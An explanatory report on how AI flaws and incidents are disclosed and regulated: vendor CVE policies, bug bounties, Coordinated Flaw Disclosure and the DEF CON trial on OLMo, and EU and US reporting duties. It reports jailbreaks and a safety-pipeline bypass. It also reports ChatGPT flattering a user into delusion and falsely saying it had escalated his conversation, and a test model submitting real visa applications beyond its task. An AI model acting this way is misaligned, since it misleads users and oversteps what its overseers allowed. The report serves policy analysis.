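OpenAI is a CVE numbering authority for its own products. Its November 2025 CVE policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes problems of "behavior or content", such as hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The company encourages people to report these through "dedicated channels". It also generally doesn't reserve identifiers for faults on its own servers, which customers couldn't patch anyway, so even an ordinary security hole in ChatGPT might never get one.

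Other vendors draw much the same line but differ in what they offer a person on the wrong side of it:

| Vendor | What it treats as a security vulnerability | Where a behaviour report goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A weakness that could compromise its systems, software or data | "Dedicated channels" for AI safety |
| Red Hat | An exploitable weakness in an AI system that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability | No route named in its AI severity guidance |
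| Cisco | The same, in a model or related software or hardware | An ethics form or e-mail for bias, a privacy form for leaked personal data |
| NVIDIA | A weakness in the software around a model, with one possible exception | No route named in its argument about CVE, which leaves behaviour to application designers |

Red Hat, which supplies AI models along with other software, uses the term "AI safety" for unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's documented purpose and does no security damage. It does not classify such behaviour as a vulnerability. Under Cisco's *Defining Artificial Intelligence Security Vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2024, a person deluded by a chatbot would have to decide whether their case was an ethics concern.

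NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument for assigning these identifiers to the software around a model rather than to the model itself. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database, an attacker can use this to extract private records. The database is working as designed, so the website needs the fix. Likewise, NVIDIA argues, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is only turning inputs into outputs as usual, and the application around it should control who can query it and check its output.

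NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before giving a model a CVE identifier. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost every case. The exception is a model that somebody has deliberately corrupted through its training data, because users can identify and remove that particular model file.

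The database comparison fits Brooks's case less well. A database returns what is in it, whereas OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' ratings, which influenced how much it flattered people. The tendency to flatter came from the model, though an application could still limit the damage, for example by interrupting very long conversations.

The CVE Program appears to be moving towards NVIDIA's position. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a working group's draft playbook on when weaknesses in AI products should get identifiers. The draft covers malicious instructions in prompts and bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models.

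The main change of 2026 is the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models find in other organisations' software. The pilot would initially run for six months. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. The pilot supplements the 2024 rules and does not change the definition of a vulnerability.

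The programme would also struggle to take on more work. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, some participants described a tenfold increase in reports, including duplicates, reports with invented evidence and findings with no security impact. The analyst Jerry Gamblin has forecast 70,135 new entries for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Adding an entry for every odd chatbot reply would greatly increase this workload.

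### What 264 vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods studied how common these exclusions are. They collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors listed by the research firm Gartner. Of these vendors, 36% had no reporting channel and 18% mentioned AI security. About 40% paid for valid reports through a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying.

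The 18% are 48 vendors. The table shows how often their policies accept or exclude some of the problems they mention.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
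| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The numbers are small, so one more policy could change some of the percentages a lot. The order still makes sense. Vendors accept reports of damage to security, whatever the technique, and become less willing to accept them as the problem gets closer to what the model writes. Brooks's complaint would fall near the bottom of the table.

Piao, Li and Woods also recorded the vendors' reasons. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five objected that researchers could not reproduce such problems reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problems. Google, for example, notes that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. Google's first point is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it is less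 reassuring when the user is the one harmed.

To compare the policies with real harm, the researchers examined 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to the end of 2024, that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. OpenAI was involved in 26% of the misinformation incidents, more than any other company, and its bounty programme treated false output as strictly out of scope.

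The comparison is rough. The incidents come largely from news coverage, which over-represents misinformation and misses security holes that a vendor quietly repairs. The 5% is a share of all 264 vendors, including those that accept no reports of any kind, but leaving those out raises it only to about 8%, so most of the gap remains. A vendor that excludes a problem from its bounty may still work on it. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, accept AI reports another way, such as through a form or an e-mail address, but don't pay for them.

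### Judging a model by its own description

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, for problems that the CVE definition leaves out. It is named after the coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities. To report a flaw, a user has to show that a model does not behave as its developer describes.

The description goes in an extended model card, a document that developers publish about a model. Under "intent", the developer states the model's purpose and, where possible, measurable targets. One example is a malware detector that wrongly flags at most 0.1% of harmless files and misses at most 10% of malicious ones. Under "scope", the developer lists known problems that it can't or won't fix within the next year, and nobody can then report those as flaws.

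A report would go through these steps:

1. A user submits sample inputs, the outputs they produced, and an argument that the outputs contradict the model card.
2. The vendor checks that the samples support the argument.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. It can ask for more data if the samples look unrepresentative.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel.
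5. The system stores the samples of an accepted flaw and tests later versions of the model against them, in case the problem returns.

An accepted flaw would get an entry on a new list, Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE.

The panel exists because vendors can dispute almost any statistical claim. If a user presents 50 biased answers, the vendor may reply that they are the worst of 50,000. The vendor may be the only party with the data to prove this, and the data may be confidential, but the panel could examine it in private and then decide. CVE handles disputes similarly, but Cattell and colleagues give their panel a larger role because the vendor would otherwise be judging its own product against its own promises.

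The proposal's main weakness is that a developer can keep behaviour from counting as a flaw by promising little. Cattell and colleagues note that the company Mistral's card for a base model, which other developers are meant to adapt, is too sparse for their process. Their "common use" clause partly deals with this by making a use of a general-purpose model reportable if enough people adopt it, even if the developer never mentioned it. Millions of people confide in chatbots, so under this clause a tendency to confirm delusions could be a flaw even if the developer doesn't describe the product as a companion. Cattell and colleagues don't say how many people are enough, so somebody would still have to set that threshold.

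A maker's claims about its product can already affect whether a flaw qualifies for a CVE identifier. The 2024 rules normally exclude techniques that only evade a detector, but make an exception if the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. A jailbreak that defeats an advertised filter might therefore already qualify, if the advertisement is precise enough about what the filter detects.

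### The trial on OLMo

Organisers tested the idea publicly in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, a separate model meant to block harmful requests. The organisers had deliberately written a model card with claims that no model could meet. Over two days, participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

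A report had to show that the problem was important, that the evidence supported it and that it contradicted the model card. The panel wanted evidence of a systematic problem and sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown only a single failure of a known kind, such as one prompt that got a harmful answer. A single failure is often enough for a software vulnerability because the bug will usually be there the next time, whereas a language model may have failed by chance.

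During the event, the panel introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer, frustrated at first by the rejections, learned to build systematic evidence and left with $2,350. The small prizes had kept him going long enough to learn, so McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping similar prizes, with limits.

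The reports also revealed a mistake in the setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of refusing the request itself, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Neither model's card would have revealed this fault, because it was in the connection between the two models. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation has to describe the whole system.

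Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The panel accepted this as a flaw and changed the model card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed court papers with invented cases. That may be true of lawyers who read model cards, but the correction did not change OLMo's answers. A change like this would have done very little for Brooks, who started with a question about pi. If a reporting system accepts it as a fix, developers can close a flaw report by editing a document.

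The trial did not test the independent panel. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, so the vendor ruled on its own flaws, although volunteers helped participants make their case. The judges also had advantages that an ordinary company would lack, such as ready access to expert advice and the chance to talk to participants face to face. In a note for the AI Village, which hosted the event, Cattell admits that the original paper doesn't discuss the limits of the process because the process was mostly untested.

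### Bounties and other proposals

Companies also run their own programmes, mostly bounties. Google and Microsoft had AI bounties in 2023, before the trial. Google runs a separate programme for abuse risks, on the grounds that these are often inherent in a product's features. Anthropic invites reports of any model safety concern about Claude. Piao, Li and Woods list nine vendors that actively encourage AI reports, including Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By August 2025, more than fifteen companies had updated their AI rules that year, seven of them addressing AI for the first time. Of 13 vendors with separate prices for AI problems, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less.

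Much of this money is paid for getting past safeguards. One programme concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. Some vendors also cover other kinds of behaviour. The travel site Skyscanner, for example, gives researchers an example query for testing bias. But bounty hunters usually try to make a model misbehave, whereas Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT to tell him if he was wrong.

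AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticises the existing programmes even for jailbreaks. Many vendors have no official route for reporting them. Those that do almost always require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements, which can prevent the researchers indefinitely from warning governments or other developers. Each developer also grades severity by its own unpublished standard, so one may treat a flaw as an emergency while another considers it minor. A shared identifier would help with this inconsistency only if it came with a shared severity scale, as CVE's does, and it would be useless to anyone whose agreement forbids mentioning the flaw.

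Bieringer and colleagues want an independent third party to oversee reports of attacks on AI. In *Mind the Gap*, they argue that adapting existing methods for this purpose is "doomed to fail", partly because nearly all models share the same known weaknesses. They also suggest a way around the secrecy of commercial models. If a string makes one company's model repeat its training data, an investigator can demonstrate the same mechanism on a public model, and other developers can then check their own. The method should also work for sycophancy if someone has identified the cause correctly, which they concede may be impossible.

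### How many runs does a report need?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer on one run and a sensible one on the next. Vendors can easily dismiss a report they can't reproduce, and five of the vendors above do so in advance. Reporters and vendors can at least use statistics to work out how many times to run a prompt when trying to reproduce the behaviour.

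Suppose that a fault appears in a share p of independent runs. The chance of not seeing it in one run is 1 − p, and the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault that appears 1% of the time, the result is 298.1, so a tester needs 299 runs.

| How often the fault appears | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
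|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A vendor that tries a prompt ten times without seeing the behaviour has therefore shown very little. Even after 299 such runs, the vendor can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%. With a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT, a much lower rate could still affect many people.

Running a short prompt 299 times is easy, but judging the answers is harder because a person or a classifier must decide which ones are faulty. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would report about three faults in 299 runs of a model that has none. Participants at DEF CON had no proper tool for labelling outputs by hand, and McGregor and colleagues consider such a tool the most valuable thing to add.

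The formula also holds only if the runs are independent. Replies within one conversation aren't, since each builds on the last, so each run has to be a fresh conversation. Nobody can repeat Brooks's three-week conversation 299 times. One substitute is to run the *DelusionEval* test, in which a model continues a real transcript, many times, although this would miss faults in how such conversations begin.

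People who look for faults can mislead in the opposite direction, because someone who tries thousands of prompts will find a few terrible answers by luck. The DEF CON organisers dealt with this by logging every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit only the failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

Defenders of flaw reports can fairly reply that ordinary software has intermittent bugs too. Some appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and these get CVE identifiers. Under the 2024 rules, "reasonable evidence" is enough, and the bug doesn't have to appear every time. The remaining difference is that an engineer can usually point to the faulty lines of code afterwards, whereas a flaw report may contain only the rate at which the behaviour occurs.

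### Versions, duplicates and partial fixes

A CVE record lists which versions of a product are vulnerable. Users of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using, and the developer may change it without notice. Cattell and colleagues note that once the developer has repaired a fault, outsiders can't reproduce it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was available for only a few days, so a researcher who spent two weeks gathering evidence would have been testing a different model by the end.

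Developers could solve much of this by showing an exact version number with each conversation and keeping old versions available to investigators. Bieringer and colleagues ask for version numbers that an ordinary user can find when filing a report. Downloadable models are easier to identify because each version is a fixed file, although others may adapt that file and pass on the fault.

Duplicates raise the question of what counts as one flaw. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE identifiers. They pointed out that these identifiers belong to vulnerabilities in particular products, not to categories of weakness or single instances. "Chatbots flatter people" is a category, and one message to Brooks is an instance. An identifier would have to go to something in between, such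 as "this version of GPT-4o affirms false beliefs in long conversations".

The CVE rules give vulnerabilities separate identifiers if a vendor could fix each one independently. Products that share the same faulty code share one identifier, and products that don't share code should get different ones. Under these rules, ChatGPT and Claude would have separate entries for sycophancy, even if similar training caused it in both. The test is less helpful within one model, because two jailbreaks with different wording may depend on the same weakness, and more training may weaken both without removing either. The rules recommend a single identifier when in doubt, which would at least have kept the large number of jailbreaks produced at DEF CON from filling a list.

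Fixes pose the most serious of these difficulties. Engineers can often remove a software bug completely by correcting a line of code. CSET found in its study of vulnerability disclosure that repairs to machine-learning systems often close a hole only partly, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. OpenAI's 65% reduction in unsatisfactory replies to distressed users is a partial fix of this kind. A record that allows only "open" or "fixed" could not describe it accurately.

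CVE already allows for incomplete fixes by letting an authority keep the old identifier for what remains or assign a new one. For model behaviour, it would make more sense to measure how often each flaw occurs in every version and close the flaw when that rate falls below an agreed limit. The malware detector in Cattell and colleagues' example has such limits in its model card.

Proving that a rate has fallen takes far more runs than finding a fault. To compare an old rate p₁ with a new rate p₂, a tester needs roughly this many runs of each version:

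n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of seeing a change that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one. If an update cuts a fault's rate from 1% to 0.5%, the tester needs about 4,700 runs of each version to detect the change. A developer could do that many runs, but a volunteer with a subscription probably couldn't.

### Would an identifier help anyone?

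The best argument against identifiers comes from NVIDIA's second question, whether users could act on them. A company that learns of a CVE entry can check whether it runs the affected software and install the fix, but a person who learns that a chatbot tends to flatter has no fix to install. If every chatbot has an entry for flattery, the entries don't help anyone choose between chatbots either. Identifiers could also have a perverse effect, because developers with detailed, ambitious model cards would have the most recorded flaws and might look worse than those who promise nothing.

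Supporters can answer that a name is useful before there is a fix. Gamblin told the CVE forum that the programme exists to solve a naming problem, and another speaker, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable, added that a CVE record isn't a guide to what to fix first. With a shared name, a psychiatrist, a support agent and a researcher could tell that they were describing the same fault. CSET recommends that disclosures about machine learning inform users as well as vendors, because fixes are slow and incomplete. Warnings are even more useful to companies that build products on someone else's model, since they can switch versions or add their own filter.

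The April 2025 update passes NVIDIA's second question fairly easily, since it affected one version between known dates and the remedy was to restore the previous one. It fails the first question because it violated no security property. That is a good reason to keep it off the CVE list, but not to leave it without an identifier. Brooks's experience a few weeks later is a weaker candidate because it involved a more general tendency whose rate nobody outside OpenAI could measure.

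A separate list would avoid adding to CVE's backlog, but vendors would need to take part. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for building on existing security infrastructure because companies already use it. A new list can grow slowly, as AVID has, even though it accepts ethics and performance problems as well as security ones. AVID also has no process for coordinating disclosure or for letting a vendor answer a report, according to Cattell and colleagues. CVE's numbering authorities are often vendors, who join partly because they get the first chance to assign identifiers to their own bugs. The operators of a flaw list could offer developers the same first chance, but a developer that regards flattery as expected behaviour would have little reason to accept.

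## What must companies report by law, and to whom?

Anyone can voluntarily report Allan Brooks's delusion or the AIXBT theft to a public database. Legal duties to report apply in narrower circumstances. A company in the EU that discovers a break-in may have to notify several authorities within 24 to 72 hours, but a company that learns its chatbot has reinforced a delusion may not have to report it to anyone, or may have to only because the user became seriously ill.

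### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, counts as serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

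The definition uses only harm, not cause or intent, so nothing on this list depends on an attacker. If a medical AI system misjudges a patient who then dies, the event can be a serious incident whether the training data were poor or somebody had tampered with them. The definition doesn't mention stolen data or models, so a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the listed outcomes.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to report serious incidents. The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the procedure. A provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten if somebody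 died. The limit is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft treats software updates and configuration changes as possible alterations. If this rule had covered ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to consider it before changing the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night. The rule may allow emergency repairs because it is about investigations, but a company would be wise to keep a copy of the faulty version.

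Most chatbots fall outside Article 73. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on credit, and safety components in infrastructure and robot-assisted surgery. A general chatbot answering questions about pi is not among them. The Act has also banned harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities since February 2025, but these bans don't oblige companies to report each case of possible harm.

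Article 55, which matters more for ChatGPT, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must report "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days.

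The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. The law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which says OpenAI had filed no formal report on one recent security incident. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

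### Deadlines in the voluntary Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the specific deadlines that Article 55 lacks. Companies can voluntarily sign its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, to help show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55, but not by the Code's deadlines. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

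Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. They mostly match those of Article 73:

| Event | Article 73 (binding, high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (voluntary, most capable models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
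| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days, for mental or physical harm |

The five-day category includes cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a model copying out its own weights. The Code covers more here than the Act, whose list of outcomes has no entry for a breach as such. The Code is also unusual in listing both cybersecurity breaches and mental harm, with the same recipient for both. A signatory that isn't sure whether an attacker caused the harm therefore knows where to send the report, but may not know which deadline applies.

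The Code also lets signatories add similar later incidents to the report on the first one, so a company would not have to file a separate report for every user harmed by a faulty update. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines suit an incident with a definite end, such as the withdrawal of the April 2025 update, but sycophancy has no such end, so a company could keep sending updates for years or declare the matter resolved too early.

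Signatories recognise that evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident, so they agree to keep track of relevant information beforehand. They also agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies a little more willing to report a death that puts them at legal risk, though a court could still examine the facts.

### Psychological disease, causation and unexpected use

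Whether a delusion counts as a serious incident depends on how regulators interpret serious harm to health. The best available indication is the Commission's draft guidance. It covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models, but it interprets the Act's only definition of a serious incident.

The draft lists "serious psychological disease" as an example of serious harm to health. A disease is serious when it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. A condition that requires a hospital stay can also qualify. The woman whose doctors described her psychosis in *You're Not Crazy* would be a fairly clear case. Brooks's case is less clear. He was hardly functioning normally when he spent 14 hours a day with a chatbot, and he later needed therapy, but a company could argue that three weeks of false beliefs without a diagnosis are not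 a disease. A user who makes terrible decisions on a chatbot's advice but remains mentally well would not meet this test.

The draft tests causation with much the same but-for test as the AI Incident Database. A likely causal link is enough to require a report, which helps in cases with several possible causes. The link can also be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. In all the examples, a professional or an organisation acts on the system's output, whereas Brooks acted on it himself. A company might treat his case differently for that reason, although the but-for test doesn't.

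OpenAI would probably rely on the draft guidance's limit for unexpected use. The guidance confines causation to cases in which people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and excludes incidents that result from users' wrong and unexpected use or from unexpected errors. OpenAI could argue that it never meant ChatGPT to be used for three weeks of nearly continuous conversation. But in October 2025 it estimated how many of its weekly users show signs of psychosis, mania or emotional attachment, so it can't easily call this kind of use unexpected.

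The limit is harder to apply to attacks. A person who hides instructions in a web page is not using the system as intended, but developers have known about the technique for years, so this misuse may well be foreseeable. The Commission doesn't say in the draft which view it takes. If regulators treated attacks as unforeseeable, a death resulting from a manipulated AI system might not be reportable under Article 73, although an identical death from an ordinary malfunction would be.

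Under the draft's definition, a system malfunctions when it doesn't perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. A provider can therefore keep failures from counting as malfunctions by promising little, as under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. However, the Act also covers incidents, and the draft includes "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions.

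All of this could still change, because the Commission appears not to have adopted a final version of the guidance. It published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* states that the Commission later planned to develop the guidance during 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Act's amendment in July 2026.

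### What the July 2026 postponement changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. News reports often call this a delay to the "high-risk rules", which suggests that incident reporting has been delayed too.

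The amendment postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. The legal alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone still apply from 2 August 2026. So Article 73 formally applies already. But the postponed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to see which provider could have a duty to report. A cautious company might report anyway, but a regulator would struggle to fine a company that didn't.

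High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates may stay outside the reporting duty for longer, because the Act will apply to their operators only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of a hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore have no duty to report an incident in 2029 if the tool's design has not changed significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030.

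The amendment also changes who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, and the AI Office will pass the information on. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as part of a broader centralisation of enforcement. The change would help a company such as OpenAI, which would otherwise have to work out in which member state a harm such as a delusion had occurred.

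The amendment does not affect Article 55. The duty to report serious incidents with the most capable models was already in force, so a chatbot's developer in the EU currently has a firmer duty to report than the maker of a hiring tool.

### Security duties for the same product

Security and privacy laws may require separate reports about the same AI product. NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data.

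| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | A significant incident at an organisation the directive covers | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification | National incident response team or other competent authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
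| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |

These deadlines are much shorter than those for harm to health. If a thief had copied the transcript of a European user in Brooks's position, the GDPR would probably have required a notice within 72 hours, because the conversation contained intimate details of his life. None of the three laws would have required a report about what ChatGPT wrote in it.

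A single intrusion can also require several reports. Suppose an attacker uses an unknown vulnerability in a chatbot's phone app to reach the developer's servers, and copies users' conversations and the model's weights. The developer might have to file one report with an incident response team under the Cyber Resilience Act, another under NIS2, a third with a data protection authority, and a fourth with the AI Office within the five days the Code allows. Whether all four apply depends on the company's size, its sector and how it supplies the product.

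The AIXBT theft shows that the law may not require anyone to report even an obvious security incident. NIS2 mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, and there were no reports that the intruder had taken personal data. If a small operator in the EU suffered the same theft today, the Cyber Resilience Act might apply, but only if the agent counted as a product that its maker had placed on the market. The face-swap fraud would be easier to classify, because Fu's entry into 23 people's accounts would probably be a personal data breach at the payment platform. Financial companies must also report major computer incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), but an incident affecting 23 accounts would hardly count as major.

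The AI Act tries to avoid some duplicate reporting. If another EU law already requires equivalent reporting for one of the listed high-risk uses, the provider must report only breaches of fundamental-rights law under Article 73. The Commission's draft applies this to AI that helps run electricity, gas and water supplies. A failure that cut off the power would be reported to the authorities for security and resilience. If the system saved electricity by disconnecting poorer districts first, the provider would report the discrimination under the AI Act.

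The same applies to medical devices. If a therapy chatbot were certified as a medical device and made a patient's delusions worse, its maker would report this under the medical device rules, and Article 73 would cover only a breach of fundamental rights. For other overlaps, including those with the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, the draft says further explanation will follow. Until then, a company that isn't sure which law applies has a good reason to send the same facts to several authorities.

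### Critical safety incidents in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of incident:

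| What happened | Type | Must someone have suffered harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Breach | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Outcome | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Behaviour | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Behaviour | No, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

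The law covers both breaches and behaviour, but requires a report only under strict conditions. A company could have the weights of a leading model stolen and have no duty to report it, as long as nobody had yet been injured. The EU's Code would require a report of the same theft within five days.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Even an update that made a model flatter its users and drove hundreds of them into psychosis would be hard to fit into this definition, because flattery is not one of these behaviours.

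Brooks's case doesn't fit the fourth kind either, because ChatGPT misled a user, not its developer, when it falsely told him that it had escalated their conversation to OpenAI's staff. The state accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as companies, so a user like Brooks could submit one, but the office would probably have to tell him that his experience didn't qualify.

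New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but large developers will have 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, and the reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline will get information to the state sooner but won't expand the kinds of harm that developers must report. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier AI.

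Another California law, SB 243, is closer to the delusion case. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT may qualify because many people confide in it, though OpenAI could argue otherwise by pointing to its other uses. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and describe the operator's procedures, without any personal information.

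This is a count of referrals, not an incident report, and a low count doesn't necessarily mean a safer chatbot. A chatbot that fails to recognise suicidal users makes few referrals, so it looks safer than one that recognises them. Without the number of users, officials also can't tell whether a rising count reflects more danger or just more users. Brooks would appear in the total only if ChatGPT had referred him to a crisis service, and SB 243 doesn't require companies to report delusions as such.

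### Federal demands in autumn 2026

No general US federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, September 2026). Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states have laws requiring notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. As in Europe, companies have well-established duties to report security breaches but very few to report dangerous AI behaviour.

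On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems. According to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load.

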